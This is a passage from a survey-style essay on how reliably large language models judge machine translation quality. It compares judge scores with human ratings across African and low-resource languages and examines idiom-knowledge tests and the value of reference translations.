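The researchers also ran the metrics on just the words that translated the idiom. The best metric with a reference reached a correlation of 0.48, while the reference-free ones ranged from 0.03 to −0.21. A negative correlation means that worse translations tended to get higher scores, possibly in part because the metrics favor literal wording. However, these metrics were trained on ratings of full sentences, so a lone phrase is an unusual input.

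Yang and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o to detect idiom errors, but it did worse than a smaller model they had trained for the task.

### African languages as targets

*SSA-COMET* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of human ratings for African languages, with more than 63,000 ratings across thirteen language pairs. The translations are all into African languages, from news sentences in English, French or Portuguese, which current judges read well. For each pair, two bilingual native speakers rated adequacy from 0 to 100. They mostly rated different translations, but both rated the same 300, which shows how closely they agreed.

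Li and colleagues used these ratings to train their own metric, also called SSA-COMET, and compared it with prompted judges on ten of the pairs. The next table gives Spearman correlations for scoring without a reference translation. The column headed "Two raters" gives the correlation between the two people's ratings of the 300 translations they both scored.

| Translation | Test ratings | Two raters | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SSA-COMET |
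|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English into Amharic | 1,166 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| English into Hausa | 1,192 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| English into Kikuyu | 1,172 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| English into Kinyarwanda | 1,210 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| English into Luo | 1,199 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| English into Twi | 1,200 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| English into Yorùbá | 1,206 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
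| French into Ewe | 1,077 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| French into Wolof | 1,175 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Portuguese into Emakhuwa | 930 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Average | | | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as SSA-COMET, a metric trained on thousands of ratings from the same project. The two are almost exactly level if we leave out Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, on which both prompted judges did far better than SSA-COMET. SSA-COMET had no training ratings for Emakhuwa, and the language model it is built on had not learned the language either.

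GPT-4o was weaker, averaging 0.51 in a separate comparison where every scorer also received a reference translation. Claude averaged 0.58, and Gemini and SSA-COMET each averaged 0.63.

Unlike the basic GEMBA prompt, each judge's prompt included five translations into the same language with their human scores. Li and colleagues report much worse results without these examples. GPT-4o and earlier Gemini and Claude models had produced many of the translations, so the judges were partly scoring output from their own model families.

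Gemini's two highest correlations are for Luo and Wolof, and its lowest is for Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers. If a shortage of training text were the main cause of poor agreement, the judges should do worst on languages such as Luo and Wolof. The human ratings may explain this order.

### When the human raters disagree

No judge can follow human ratings closely if the ratings are unreliable. The two Zulu raters' scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.25 and a Spearman correlation of 0.11, so one rater's ranking of the translations barely predicted the other's. Agreement was also low for Igbo (0.31 and 0.25) and Lingala (0.40 and 0.34). Li and colleagues left all three languages out of the test.

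Disagreement between people limits how strongly a judge's scores can be expected to correlate with theirs. Suppose each person's score is the true quality plus a random error, and both people's errors are equally large and unrelated. If the two people's scores have a Pearson correlation of *r*, a judge that knew the true quality exactly would have an expected correlation of √*r* with either person. For Zulu, where *r* is 0.25, a perfect judge would have an expected correlation of 0.5, so a correlation of 0.3 would not show that a judge was poor.

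Under the model, rater disagreement may also account for a good part of the gap between Hausa and Luo in Gemini's agreement with people. The Pearson correlation between the two raters was 0.41 for Hausa and 0.74 for Luo, which gives limits of 0.64 and 0.86. Gemini's correlations without a reference were 0.41 and 0.72. Dividing them by those limits gives 0.65 and 0.84, which narrows the gap from 0.31 to 0.19.

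These limits are rough. SSA-COMET's Pearson correlation for Kinyarwanda was 0.79, above the limit of 0.70. One reason may be that Li and colleagues cleaned the ratings before the test. They removed some of the highest-rated translations that shared few character sequences with the reference, and some of the lowest-rated ones that shared many. This probably removed careless ratings, but it may also have removed correct ones on which an automatic scorer is likely to disagree with people, such as a high rating for a good translation with unusual wording.

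Across the ten languages in the table, Gemini tended to agree more with the raters where the raters agreed more with each other (Spearman correlation 0.79). Unreliable ratings would produce this pattern, and so would differences in the spread of quality, because both people and judges find it easier to rank translations when some are excellent and others are terrible. Translations into Zulu were generally good, which left the raters with small differences to rank, while those into Kikuyu and Wolof were much weaker. Either way, a higher correlation in one language than in another may be weak evidence that the judge knows that language better.

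Random errors in human ratings can only make a judge look less knowledgeable than it is, but errors that people and judges share can make it look more knowledgeable. If a rater and a judge both reward smooth writing too much, that shared bias will raise the correlation between their scores.

### Verdicts on the same content in different languages

Researchers can also test a judge without human ratings by changing only the language and checking whether the verdict stays the same. Fu and Liu (2025) did this in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, testing GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3, Qwen-2.5 and Aya-Expanse on five tasks in 25 languages. They showed the judges only correct answers from the dataset, so an ideal judge would accept them all.

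The translation task had 196 items in each of eight languages: Chinese, Czech, English, German, Hebrew, Japanese, Russian and Ukrainian. Fu and Liu measured each judge's consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two raters, treating the judge's verdicts in each language as a separate rater. Kappa ranged from 0.08 to 0.21, depending on the judge and on whether it gave a yes-or-no verdict or a grade from 1 to 5.

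GPT-3.5's kappa of 0.13 corresponds to giving the same verdict in two languages about 90 percent of the time. That is more consistent than such a low kappa might suggest, but only because GPT-3.5 accepted 94 percent of the correct translations. A judge that accepted 94 percent of items at random in every language would give the same verdict in two languages 89 percent of the time (0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.89). GPT-3.5's few rejections fell on different items in different languages, with little more overlap than chance would produce, which suggests that they had little to do with the content.

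Fu and Liu also report lower consistency in low-resource languages, but that result comes from tasks other than translation. On mathematics questions, for example, one model's verdicts in Telugu and English had a kappa of 0.002. Most of the languages in the translation task have plenty of data. Because all the answers were correct, the study can't show whether judges miss more mistakes in some languages than in others.

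### Ranking systems and scoring single answers

*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) shows that judges can agree with people much more closely on systems than on single outputs. In one part of the task, people rated more than 7,000 texts written by sixteen models in ten languages, and thirteen judges scored the same texts.

Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 agreed with people 95 percent of the time on which of two models wrote better. When judges compared two responses to the same prompt, with ties allowed, the best one agreed with people only 57 percent of the time. Mistral 7B reached 55 percent on models, which is close to chance, and 45 percent on pairs of responses. Judges of multilingual summaries also agreed with people more often about models than about responses, with highest rates of 91 and 51 percent. The 2026 WMT results in *Hy-MT3*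 also concern system rankings.

Even rankings can go wrong when all the judges miss the same errors. For translation, the organisers' automatic ranking combined two reference-free judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, with three trained metrics. Human raters sharply marked down translations from English into Egyptian Arabic because most of the models had written standard Arabic instead. They also found DeepSeek V3 much weaker in Serbian than the automatic ranking had indicated. Egyptian Arabic and Serbian were both target languages in these cases.

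For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the two lowest-resource targets, the organisers relied on chrF++ instead of the judges because nobody had established that the other methods were reliable for these languages. chrF++ counts shared characters and words, so it requires no knowledge of either language.

### Equal agreement at every resource level

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *M-GATE*, the benchmark in which models translate English sentences into another language and back. To check its judges, three professional linguists each scored 300 of these round trips from 1 to 5. The sample covers twelve languages in three groups of 100 items:

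- German, Japanese, Arabic and Chinese (high-resource)
- Czech, Thai, Tamil and Khmer (medium-resource)
- Tagalog, Assamese, Tigrinya and Dzongkha (low-resource)

The judges were GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The average of their scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 with the average of the linguists' scores. The correlation was 0.80 for the high-resource languages, 0.77 for the medium-resource ones and 0.78 for the low-resource ones. With 100 items in each group, these differences are well within the margin of error. The judges' average score matched the linguists' for the low-resource languages and was 0.29 points lower for the high-resource ones.

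This carefully gathered evidence seems to conflict with the weak results for Nepali, Sinhala and Telugu. Several differences between the studies could explain why.

#### Newer models

The M-GATE judges are about two years newer than those Sindhujan and colleagues tested, and better models agree more with people. With a reference translation, average correlation with the African ratings rose from 0.45 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.54 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three scored the same translations, so the gain must come from the models.

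Recent models are also better at low-resource languages. In M-GATE's translation test, the average score for these languages on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.33 for the earliest models to 0.51 for more recent ones, and the best reached about 0.74. High-resource languages still scored higher, at about 0.85. M-GATE also tested whether models could spot grammatical errors in sentences that linguists had designed to fool them. The best model was right about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Better models can explain a higher correlation overall, but because these gaps remain, they can't explain why the correlation was the same for German as for Dzongkha.

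#### Averaging

A single M-GATE judge and a single linguist had an average correlation of only 0.65, compared with 0.78 between the judges' average scores and the linguists' average scores. Averaging can explain almost all of this difference, because it removes some of the random error in individual scores. The linguists' scores correlated with each other at 0.71, so the average of three linguists has (1 + 2 × 0.71) / 3 = 0.81 of the variance of one linguist's scores. The same calculation gives 0.89 for the judges, whose scores correlated with each other at 0.83. Dividing 0.65 by √(0.81 × 0.89) gives an expected correlation of 0.77 between the averages, close to the reported 0.78.

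The 0.65 figure is the better comparison with the African results, because that study compared each judge's scores with one person's scores per translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average Pearson correlation without a reference was 0.62 there, so most of M-GATE's apparent advantage disappears. But M-GATE used averages for all three groups of languages, so averaging can't explain why the groups came out equal.

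#### Ordinary text

M-GATE deliberately uses sentences whose meaning tends to get lost in translation, so judges don't look good on it just because the sentences are easy. Of the 100 English sentences, 15 contain idioms or other fixed expressions, 26 depend on things like irony or hints, and only 6 are simple controls.

For every sentence except the controls, the judges' prompt included the meaning that the round trip had to preserve. With "It's raining cats and dogs, so the game is off", the prompt would include an explanation that it is raining heavily, so a judge would not need to know the idiom. The human raters saw the same explanations, which probably also brought their scores closer to the judges'.

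#### A wide spread of quality

Most round trips in normal use score near the top of the scale, but M-GATE's comparison with people used equal numbers from four score ranges, from very bad to very good. A wider spread of quality raises the correlation even when the raters are no more accurate.

If the judges' average and the linguists' average each equal the true quality plus an unrelated error of the same typical size, a correlation of 0.78 means that the variance in quality is about 3.5 times the variance of either error. If the translations differed half as much in quality, the variance in quality would be a quarter as large, and the correlation would fall to about 0.47 with the same judges and linguists.

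The designers also sampled from the same four score ranges for each group, so Dzongkha and German contributed a similar mix of good and bad round-trip translations. In ordinary use, the mix would differ between languages, and the correlations probably would too.

#### The language that the judge has to read

M-GATE's judges and linguists compare an English text with its round-trip translation into English, so they never see the low-resource language. The paper gives this as the reason agreement between them holds up in low-resource languages. M-GATE's designers chose round-trip translation because they considered judges unreliable at reading such languages directly.

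M-GATE's judges could find out from English what the translation should say. This explains the equal correlations, whereas newer models and averaging can't. It also removes most of the conflict with the other studies, since Sindhujan and colleagues' judges had to get that information from Nepali or Sinhala.

The drawback is that the score measures the round trip and not the translation in the middle. A model might translate an English idiom into Dzongkha word for word, producing a sentence that makes no sense to a Dzongkha reader, and then translate it back into the original idiom. The judges and the linguists would agree perfectly, because both would give that round trip full marks.

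## Can a multiple-choice test show whether a judge knows enough?

To compare a judge with human raters, researchers need people who read both languages, who are hard to find for many languages. A knowledge test is easier to run. Before using the judge, a researcher asks it questions with known answers, such as what an idiom means.

If a judge can't pick out "a young child learns to walk for the first time" from five possible meanings of 걸음발 타다, it is unlikely to come up with that meaning on its own while reading a Korean sentence. Any score it gives to the translation "Our youngest started to walk" must then rest on something else, such as the fluency of the English.

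Hardly anyone seems to have screened translation judges this way. Researchers usually check a judge's verdicts instead. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers on multilingual or low-resource work, found that 23 had compared the judge with people or known labels, or had experts evaluate it, in at least one language. Kranti and Vajjala first tested what their judges knew, but those judges marked open-ended answers, not translations.

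Researchers sometimes screen human raters more strictly. For the study of Chinese idioms described earlier, Yang and colleagues gave twenty native Chinese speakers a 30-question quiz and kept the five highest scorers. The quiz covered the error categories the raters would use, so it tested their understanding of the task more than their knowledge of idioms.

Researchers still rely on the judge's own knowledge. One of the prompts in *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) gives the judge an English sentence, the idiom in it and a Chinese translation, and asks for a score from 1 to 3 without supplying the idiom's meaning. A strong model probably knows most common English idioms. Kim and colleagues warn against relying on the judge's knowledge in lower-resource languages, citing their own multiple-choice results. They used the test to find idioms that the translating models didn't know,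 not to screen judges.

### How the MIDAS test works

MIDAS, the dataset that includes 걸음발 타다, has 64,660 idioms: 9,766 in English, 10,097 in German, 11,851 in Chinese, 11,316 in Korean, 8,051 in Arabic and 13,579 in Turkish. Most come from published dictionaries, and the English ones come from Wiktionary. Language models shortened many of the definitions, and human annotators checked them.

Each question gives an idiom and five meanings, all in the idiom's own language. The four wrong answers are the meanings of other idioms in the dataset. A program builds the question as follows:

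1. It turns every idiom and every meaning into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
2. It ranks the other idioms' meanings by how close they are to the wording of the idiom, and ranks them again by how close they are to its correct meaning.
3. It discards the top 1 percent of each ranking, because those meanings may also be correct.
4. It takes the next two meanings from each ranking as wrong answers.
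5. It shuffles the five options three times, with the correct answer in a different position each time.

The model answers all three versions and gets credit only if it is right every time. For 걸음발 타다, the options might be these, with invented wrong answers:

- A young child learns to walk for the first time (correct)
- To walk carefully (close to the wording)
- To travel on horseback (close to the wording)
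- A baby says its first words (close to the meaning)
- A child grows up quickly (close to the meaning)

A model that interprets the idiom as "tread carefully" will choose the second option, but one that knows only that the idiom has something to do with small children still has three options to choose from.

Kim and colleagues tested four models and report these percentages of correct answers:

| Language | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-32B | Aya-Expanse-32B |
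|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.13 | 90.34 | 83.71 | 81.71 |
| German | 88.08 | 83.94 | 73.94 | 71.77 |
| Chinese | 91.44 | 95.65 | 93.35 | 75.45 |
| Korean | 72.72 | 55.64 | 51.39 | 49.89 |
| Arabic | 72.85 | 75.53 | 71.25 | 65.62 |
| Turkish | 71.82 | 62.52 | 40.31 | 48.94 |

A model's good score in one language is weak evidence that it will do well in another. Qwen2.5-32B beat GPT-4o in Chinese but got only 40 percent in Turkish. All four models date from 2024, so the figures don't measure how well current judges would do.

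### Correcting for guesses

Some of a model's correct answers may be lucky, so a score of 72 percent doesn't mean that it knows 72 percent of the idioms. The number of lucky answers depends on what the model does when it doesn't know an idiom.

If a model guesses at random each time, its chance of being right all three times is 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 0.8 percent. If it always chooses the same number or letter, it never passes, because the correct answer is never in the same position twice. But a model may choose the same plausible meaning in all three versions. That is only one guess, so it passes 20 percent of the time.

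Let *k* be the share of idioms the model knows and *g* the share of the rest that it passes by guessing. If it always passes the idioms it knows, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so *k* = (score − *g*) / (1 − *g*). For GPT-4o in Turkish, with *g* at 0.2, *k* is (0.7182 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 65 percent. The next table shows how this estimate changes with the assumed value of *g*.

| What the model does when it doesn't know | Unknown idioms passed | Estimated share known |
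|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the same position | 0% | 72% |
| Guesses again each time | 0.8% | 72% |
| Picks one of five meanings and keeps it | 20% | 65% |
| Rules out two, picks one of the other three and keeps it | 33% | 58% |

If *g* is 0.2, GPT-4o would know about 89 percent of the English idioms and 66 percent of the Korean ones. Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 40 percent in Turkish, would know only 25 percent of the idioms in that language.

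Under the same assumption, about one in ten of GPT-4o's passes in Turkish would be lucky guesses, compared with more than one in three of Qwen2.5-32B's, so a pass on a single idiom is weaker evidence that Qwen2.5-32B knows it.

The test can also underestimate what a model knows. A model that knows an idiom but gets one answer in twenty wrong will get all three versions right only 86 percent of the time (0.95³). If a wrong answer matches the literal reading, a model that doesn't know the idiom may tend to choose it, and would then guess correctly less than 20 percent of the time.

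### Memory, context and reasoning

To find out where the correct answers come from, Kim and colleagues also tested whether models had memorised the idioms. They left out idioms whose endings were easy to guess, then showed the model each remaining idiom without its last word, as in "every cloud has a silver", and asked it to supply the word. GPT-4o completed 67 percent of these idioms in English, 35 percent in Turkish and 26 percent in Korean.

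They then compared GPT-4o's multiple-choice results on 731 idioms it had completed and 731 it hadn't, in each language:

| Language | Completed | Not completed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 96% | 90% |
| Korean | 83% | 73% |
| Turkish | 86% | 72% |

A model that has memorised the words of an idiom is clearly more likely to know what it means, but it can do one without the other. GPT-4o failed the multiple-choice question on about one in six of the Korean idioms it could complete, and passed it on most of those it couldn't.

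A model can pass the test without having memorised an idiom by working out its meaning from the words. The researchers showed each model the idioms with their meanings and asked it to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily the meaning could be inferred from the parts. In every language, models gave higher ratings to the idioms they had answered correctly. For GPT-4o in Korean, the average was 1.95 for correct answers and 1.63 for wrong ones. Failures may therefore be more common among idioms whose meanings are hard to infer from their words, which are also the ones that lose the most meaning in a literal translation. The ratings are only indirect evidence, because a model may rate an idiom as easier to infer if it already knows the meaning.

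#### An example sentence

Adding a sentence that contained the idiom raised every model's accuracy in the five languages that had example sentences. This comparison used about 3,700 idioms per language.

| Model and language | Idiom alone | Idiom in a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 91.5% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o, Korean | 75.9% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o, Turkish | 71.2% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Korean | 51.5% | 82.1% |
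| Qwen2.5-32B, Turkish | 37.3% | 69.2% |

The higher scores may not be the better guide, even though a judge also sees idioms in sentences, because the model in this test can try each listed meaning in the sentence to see which one fits. In the sentence about the youngest child and the laughing household, learning to walk fits better than travelling on horseback. A judge without a reference translation has no such list. It must work out the meaning itself, and the sentence alone may not be enough, since it would also make sense if the child had started to tell jokes.

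#### Step-by-step reasoning

Telling Qwen2.5-32B to think step by step in the language of the question improved its results in Korean and Turkish but worsened them in English, German, Chinese and Arabic. QwQ-32B, a version of the model trained to reason, did better than every Qwen2.5 setting in all six languages when it reasoned before answering.

The gains in Korean and Turkish contrast with the Greek results of Marmonier and colleagues, where reasoning strengthened most judges' preference for literal translations. The tasks may explain the difference. A model comparing five meanings can correct a misreading by noticing that another option fits better, but a judge that misreads an idiom may have nothing to alert it to the mistake.

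### Idioms in eighteen languages

A newer test covers more low-resource languages and more recent models. Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) introduced MIDI, a test with 2,278 idioms in eighteen languages and dialects, in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*. They class Chinese, Japanese and Russian as high-resource, and Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic as medium-resource. The other twelve, which include Yoruba, Kazakh, Tamil, Javanese and Moroccan Arabic, are classed as low-resource.

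Native speakers collected the idioms and wrote a sentence for each. GPT-5 drafted short conversations, which the native speakers revised. For Yoruba, Minangkabau and Emirati Arabic, they had to rewrite nearly everything. Where possible, each idiom appears in both its figurative and literal senses.

The questions about idioms in context have four options: the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and a wrong answer of each type. The researchers also asked for the figurative meaning of each idiom without context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

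| Model and setting | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, idiom alone | 98.8 | 97.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, sentence | 67.5 | 89.5 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, conversation | 71.2 | 90.9 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5.2, idiom alone | 97.8 | 94.4 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.2, sentence | 65.1 | 90.0 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2, conversation | 67.1 | 91.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B, idiom alone | 96.4 | 86.9 | 67.3 |
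| Gemma-3 27B, sentence | 67.5 | 86.9 | 58.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B, conversation | 73.2 | 90.0 | 70.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 did well on idioms shown without context, even in low-resource languages. Gemma-3, an openly available model, matched them in high-resource languages but fell well behind in low-resource ones. Showing an idiom in a conversation helped more than showing it in a sentence, especially in low-resource languages. Newer models have since replaced all three.

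Context seems to lower accuracy in many cases, but only because the questions with context include literal uses of the phrases. When the phrase was used as an idiom, GPT-5.2 was right 97 percent of the time in high- and medium-resource languages and 87 percent in low-resource ones. When it was used literally, the model was right only 35 percent of the time in high-resource languages, 77 percent in medium-resource ones and 59 percent in low-resource ones. The equivalent mistake in English would be to read that a cow kicked a bucket and answer that the cow had died.

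A judge with this habit might mark down a correct translation of a literal phrase because it treats the phrase as an idiom, which would be the opposite of literality bias. A test that covers only figurative meanings would not detect this error.

The high scores for medium-resource languages also need explaining. Almheiri and colleagues point out that this group has fewer literal questions and that the Vietnamese set has none. But this explains only a small part of the difference. If figurative and literal questions counted equally, GPT-5.2 would still score about 87 percent in medium-resource languages and 66 percent in high-resource ones. Part of the remaining gap may come from the literal options, which the researchers wrote to fit the conversations. Some don't fit the separate sentences well, especially in Japanese.

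Guessing can matter more here than in MIDAS. A model that assumes every phrase is figurative can rule out the two literal options and has a 50 percent chance of guessing correctly between the other two. If the models did this for every figurative idiom they didn't know, GPT-5.2's score of 87 percent in low-resource languages would mean it knew about 73 percent of the idioms, and Gemma-3's 76 percent would mean it knew about 53 percent.

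Native speakers answered the questions for a tenth of the idioms in nine languages, to check that the questions were clear. They averaged 94 percent. On the same questions, the best proprietary model for each language averaged 81 percent and the best open model averaged 72 percent. In Yoruba, native speakers scored 96 percent, the best proprietary model scored 89 percent, and the best open model scored 23 percent, about what guessing would give. Most of these languages had only about ten idioms in the sample, so the averages are more reliable than the scores for any one language.

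### Wrong answers that reveal the mistake

In some tests, each wrong answer is chosen to point to a different kind of mistake. In *G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the model sees an idiom in one language and must choose the idiom with the same meaning in another. The dataset has 18,785 pairs of idioms in nine languages: Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish.

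The Chinese idiom 守口如瓶, literally "guard the mouth like a bottle", means to keep quiet about something. Invented English options show how the test works:

| Option | Type | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one's lips sealed | Correct | The model matched the meanings |
| Guard the mouth like a bottle | Literal translation | It translated the words |
| Hit the bottle | Shared word | It matched "bottle" |
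| Spill the beans | Related but opposite | It knew the subject but not the meaning |

The model answers each question once, so guessing gives 25 percent. The table shows average accuracy by target language.

| Model | Into Chinese | Into English | Into other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8% | 66.5% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 69.4% | 66.7% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 56.8% | 57.8% | 47.4% |
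| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 56.8% | 55.5% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 41.2% | 39.6% | 31.3% |

The literal translation was the most common wrong choice, especially when the target was neither Chinese nor English. Models that make this mistake may well show literality bias as judges, but Ye and colleagues did not have them score translations.

It is harder to tell which language caused a mistake. A model may choose the literal translation because it doesn't know the source idiom, or because it doesn't recognise the correct idiom in the target language. The results are grouped by target language, so they don't separate these two causes. Translation into English comes closest to isolating knowledge of the source, since these models know English well, but even there the best score was 67 percent.

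Flaws in the test may explain some of those errors. The researchers matched idioms automatically by comparing their English definitions. When three language models checked samples from every language pair except Chinese–English, they rated about 69 percent of the matches as fully equivalent and another 24 percent as partly equivalent. A model taking the test could reasonably prefer a clear literal translation to an idiom that is only roughly right.

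### From a test score to a judge's fitness

Even a well-built test measures something narrower than the ability to judge. Its results can mislead in both directions.

#### Recognising a meaning and using it

A multiple-choice test shows whether a model can recognise a meaning, but not whether it can use that meaning.

Ye and colleagues also had models write an equivalent idiom instead of choosing one. People checked 200 answers that Qwen3-8B wrote without being given the source idiom's meaning and 200 that it wrote with an English definition. Removing unusable answers left 189 in each group. Qwen3-8B gave a correct idiom in 53 cases without the definition and 123 with it, and literal translations fell from 60 to 6. Even with the definition, 66 answers were wrong, including 30 that had the right meaning but weren't idioms.

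Writing an idiom is harder than judging one, so these figures don't predict how often a judge would fail. But they show that a model can have the meaning available and still use it badly.

#### The wording of the answers

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, tested how much a score depends on wording. They trained English and Spanish models from scratch on the same material, using a language model to translate it into Spanish, so the models had seen the same facts. On multiple-choice science questions, the smallest English model scored 71.6 percent and its Spanish counterpart 66.3 percent. When the two models wrote their own answers, they scored 33.1 and 33.2 percent.

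Rewording only the correct answers, and using the version each model assigned the highest probability, raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 points. Rewording only the wrong answers lowered it by about 12 or 13 points. The ParaEval method scores every option by the most likely of several wordings, which reduced the difference between models with the same knowledge to less than 1 point.

The researchers compared the probabilities that each of these models assigned to the text of the answers instead of having it choose a number, which makes wording especially important. In MIDAS, the model replies with the number of an option, so the effect of wording may be smaller. Still, part of the gap between English and Korean could come from how the definitions are written. GPT-4o helped edit the Korean ones, which might have made their wording more familiar to it, although the wrong options come from the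 same edited definitions.

#### Questions the model has already seen

MIDAS draws on dictionaries, and some of that material is freely available online, so a model may have been trained on the definitions. A judge that learned an idiom this way does know what it means, but it may not recognise the idiom when its form changes in a sentence.

Memorised test questions are a greater problem, because the score is then poor evidence of how well a model knows idioms outside the test. The MIDI sentences were written from scratch to keep them out of the training data of the models being tested. The dataset is now public, so later models may have been trained on it.

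#### Failing for another reason

A model can also fail because it handles the test badly. MIDI includes a check in which the model gets the idiom in context and its English meaning, and must choose the figurative meaning. In low-resource languages, Gemma-3 27B improved from 67 percent on idioms alone to 91 percent with this help, so missing knowledge probably explains most of its earlier failures. Qwen3-4B improved only from 24 to 32 percent, where guessing gives 25. Because it could barely answer the questions even with the meaning supplied, its low score on the original test can't show how many idioms it knew.

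#### Knowing the subject and grading the work

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The first part was a 50-question multiple-choice test of legal knowledge. Without looking anything up, GPT-4.1 answered 72 percent of the questions correctly, and Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik each answered 64 percent.

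The models then had to write a ruling on a case, this time with access to laws and earlier decisions. The official examiners marked the rulings out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o also marked them, using the examiners' criteria and a correct legal analysis of the case.

| Ruling written by | Examiners, total | GPT-4o, total | Examiners, use of law (of 30) | GPT-4o, use of law (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
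| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o passed all three failing rulings and gave similar marks to the best and the worst. Its marks for language were much closer to the examiners'. It gave each ruling 8 out of 10, while the examiners gave 7, 7 and 3. The examiners noted that the better rulings looked professional until they read them carefully.

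GPT-4o did not take the knowledge test, so the study doesn't show one model passing the test and then grading badly. The study also included only three rulings. But GPT-4o had the correct analysis in its prompt and still missed serious mistakes, so a lack of information can't fully explain its marks. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then misjudged the same answer.

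### What a fail shows and what a pass leaves open

A wrong answer is most informative when the judge can answer the same question correctly after being told what the expression means. The judge then probably doesn't know the expression, so its reference-free scores for translations of it have no sound basis. Some scores may still be right by luck or because the context revealed the meaning.

A judge that fails on some idioms can still be useful for the language as a whole. Suppose one sentence in ten contains an idiom and the judge doesn't know 35 percent of the idioms. The gap then affects 3.5 percent of sentences, compared with 35 percent in a collection where every sentence contains an idiom. The share in ordinary text may be even lower than 3.5 percent, because a dictionary-based test counts rare idioms as heavily as common ones.

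A judge that passes can recognise a meaning in a list, but it may not recall that meaning without help or prefer it to a literal reading when giving a score. Many of the judges that Marmonier and colleagues tested favoured literal translations even of common English idioms, some of which they may well have known. The test also doesn't measure how well the judge knows the target language, or whether it overlooks wrong content when the writing is good, as the judge of Igbo answers that Uzor and colleagues compared with a linguist seems to have done.

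The most direct way to find out whether passing the test predicts good judging would be to test a judge on a set of idioms, have it score translations of them, and compare its scores with people's. If it agreed with people no more closely on the idioms it got right than on those it got wrong, the test would be a poor way to choose a judge. Kim and colleagues had most of the material for this comparison, since GPT-4o took their test and also scored translations from Korean and Turkish that people had rated.

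## How much does a human reference translation help, and does the judge follow it?

A judge that can't interpret a Korean idiom can still score a translation of it correctly if it also receives a good human translation. Suppose the reference translation of the sentence about the youngest child is "Our youngest started to walk, and the whole house filled with laughter." The judge can reject "Our youngest started to tread carefully" because its meaning differs from the reference. It can accept "The baby of the family took a first step, and everyone at home burst out laughing", which shares few words with the reference but has the same meaning.

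The judge needs only English to compare a translation with the human reference. The human translator supplies the knowledge of Korean, so correct scores no longer show that the judge knows any. The judge's limited knowledge of the source language still matters when the two translations differ in a way it can resolve only by reading the source, as in the earlier sentence about Ravi and Mohan.

How much a reference helps also depends on the direction of translation. When a judge scores a translation from English into Maasai, the reference is in Maasai. A judge that reads little Maasai can match words between the translation and the reference, but it may not be able to tell whether a difference is important.

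The round trips in *M-GATE*, described earlier, don't require a human reference, but only because they start from English. If the source is Korean, translating the English candidate back produces a second Korean text, which doesn't help a judge that can't read Korean.

### Source, reference or both

*Lost in the Source Language* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared four versions of a GEMBA prompt, which gave the judge the candidate translation alone, with the source, with a reference, or with both. The study tested GPT-3.5, three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral-7B on three well-resourced language pairs.

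The table gives the results for GPT-3.5. The second column shows how often it agreed with people on which of two translation systems was better, across all three pairs. The other columns show Kendall correlations with human ratings of single segments.

| Given with the candidate | Agreement on systems | Chinese into English | English into German | English into Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.9% | 0.228 | 0.181 | 0.195 |
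| Source | 87.6% | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.219 |
| Reference | 89.1% | 0.286 | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| Both | 87.6% | 0.274 | 0.255 | 0.211 |

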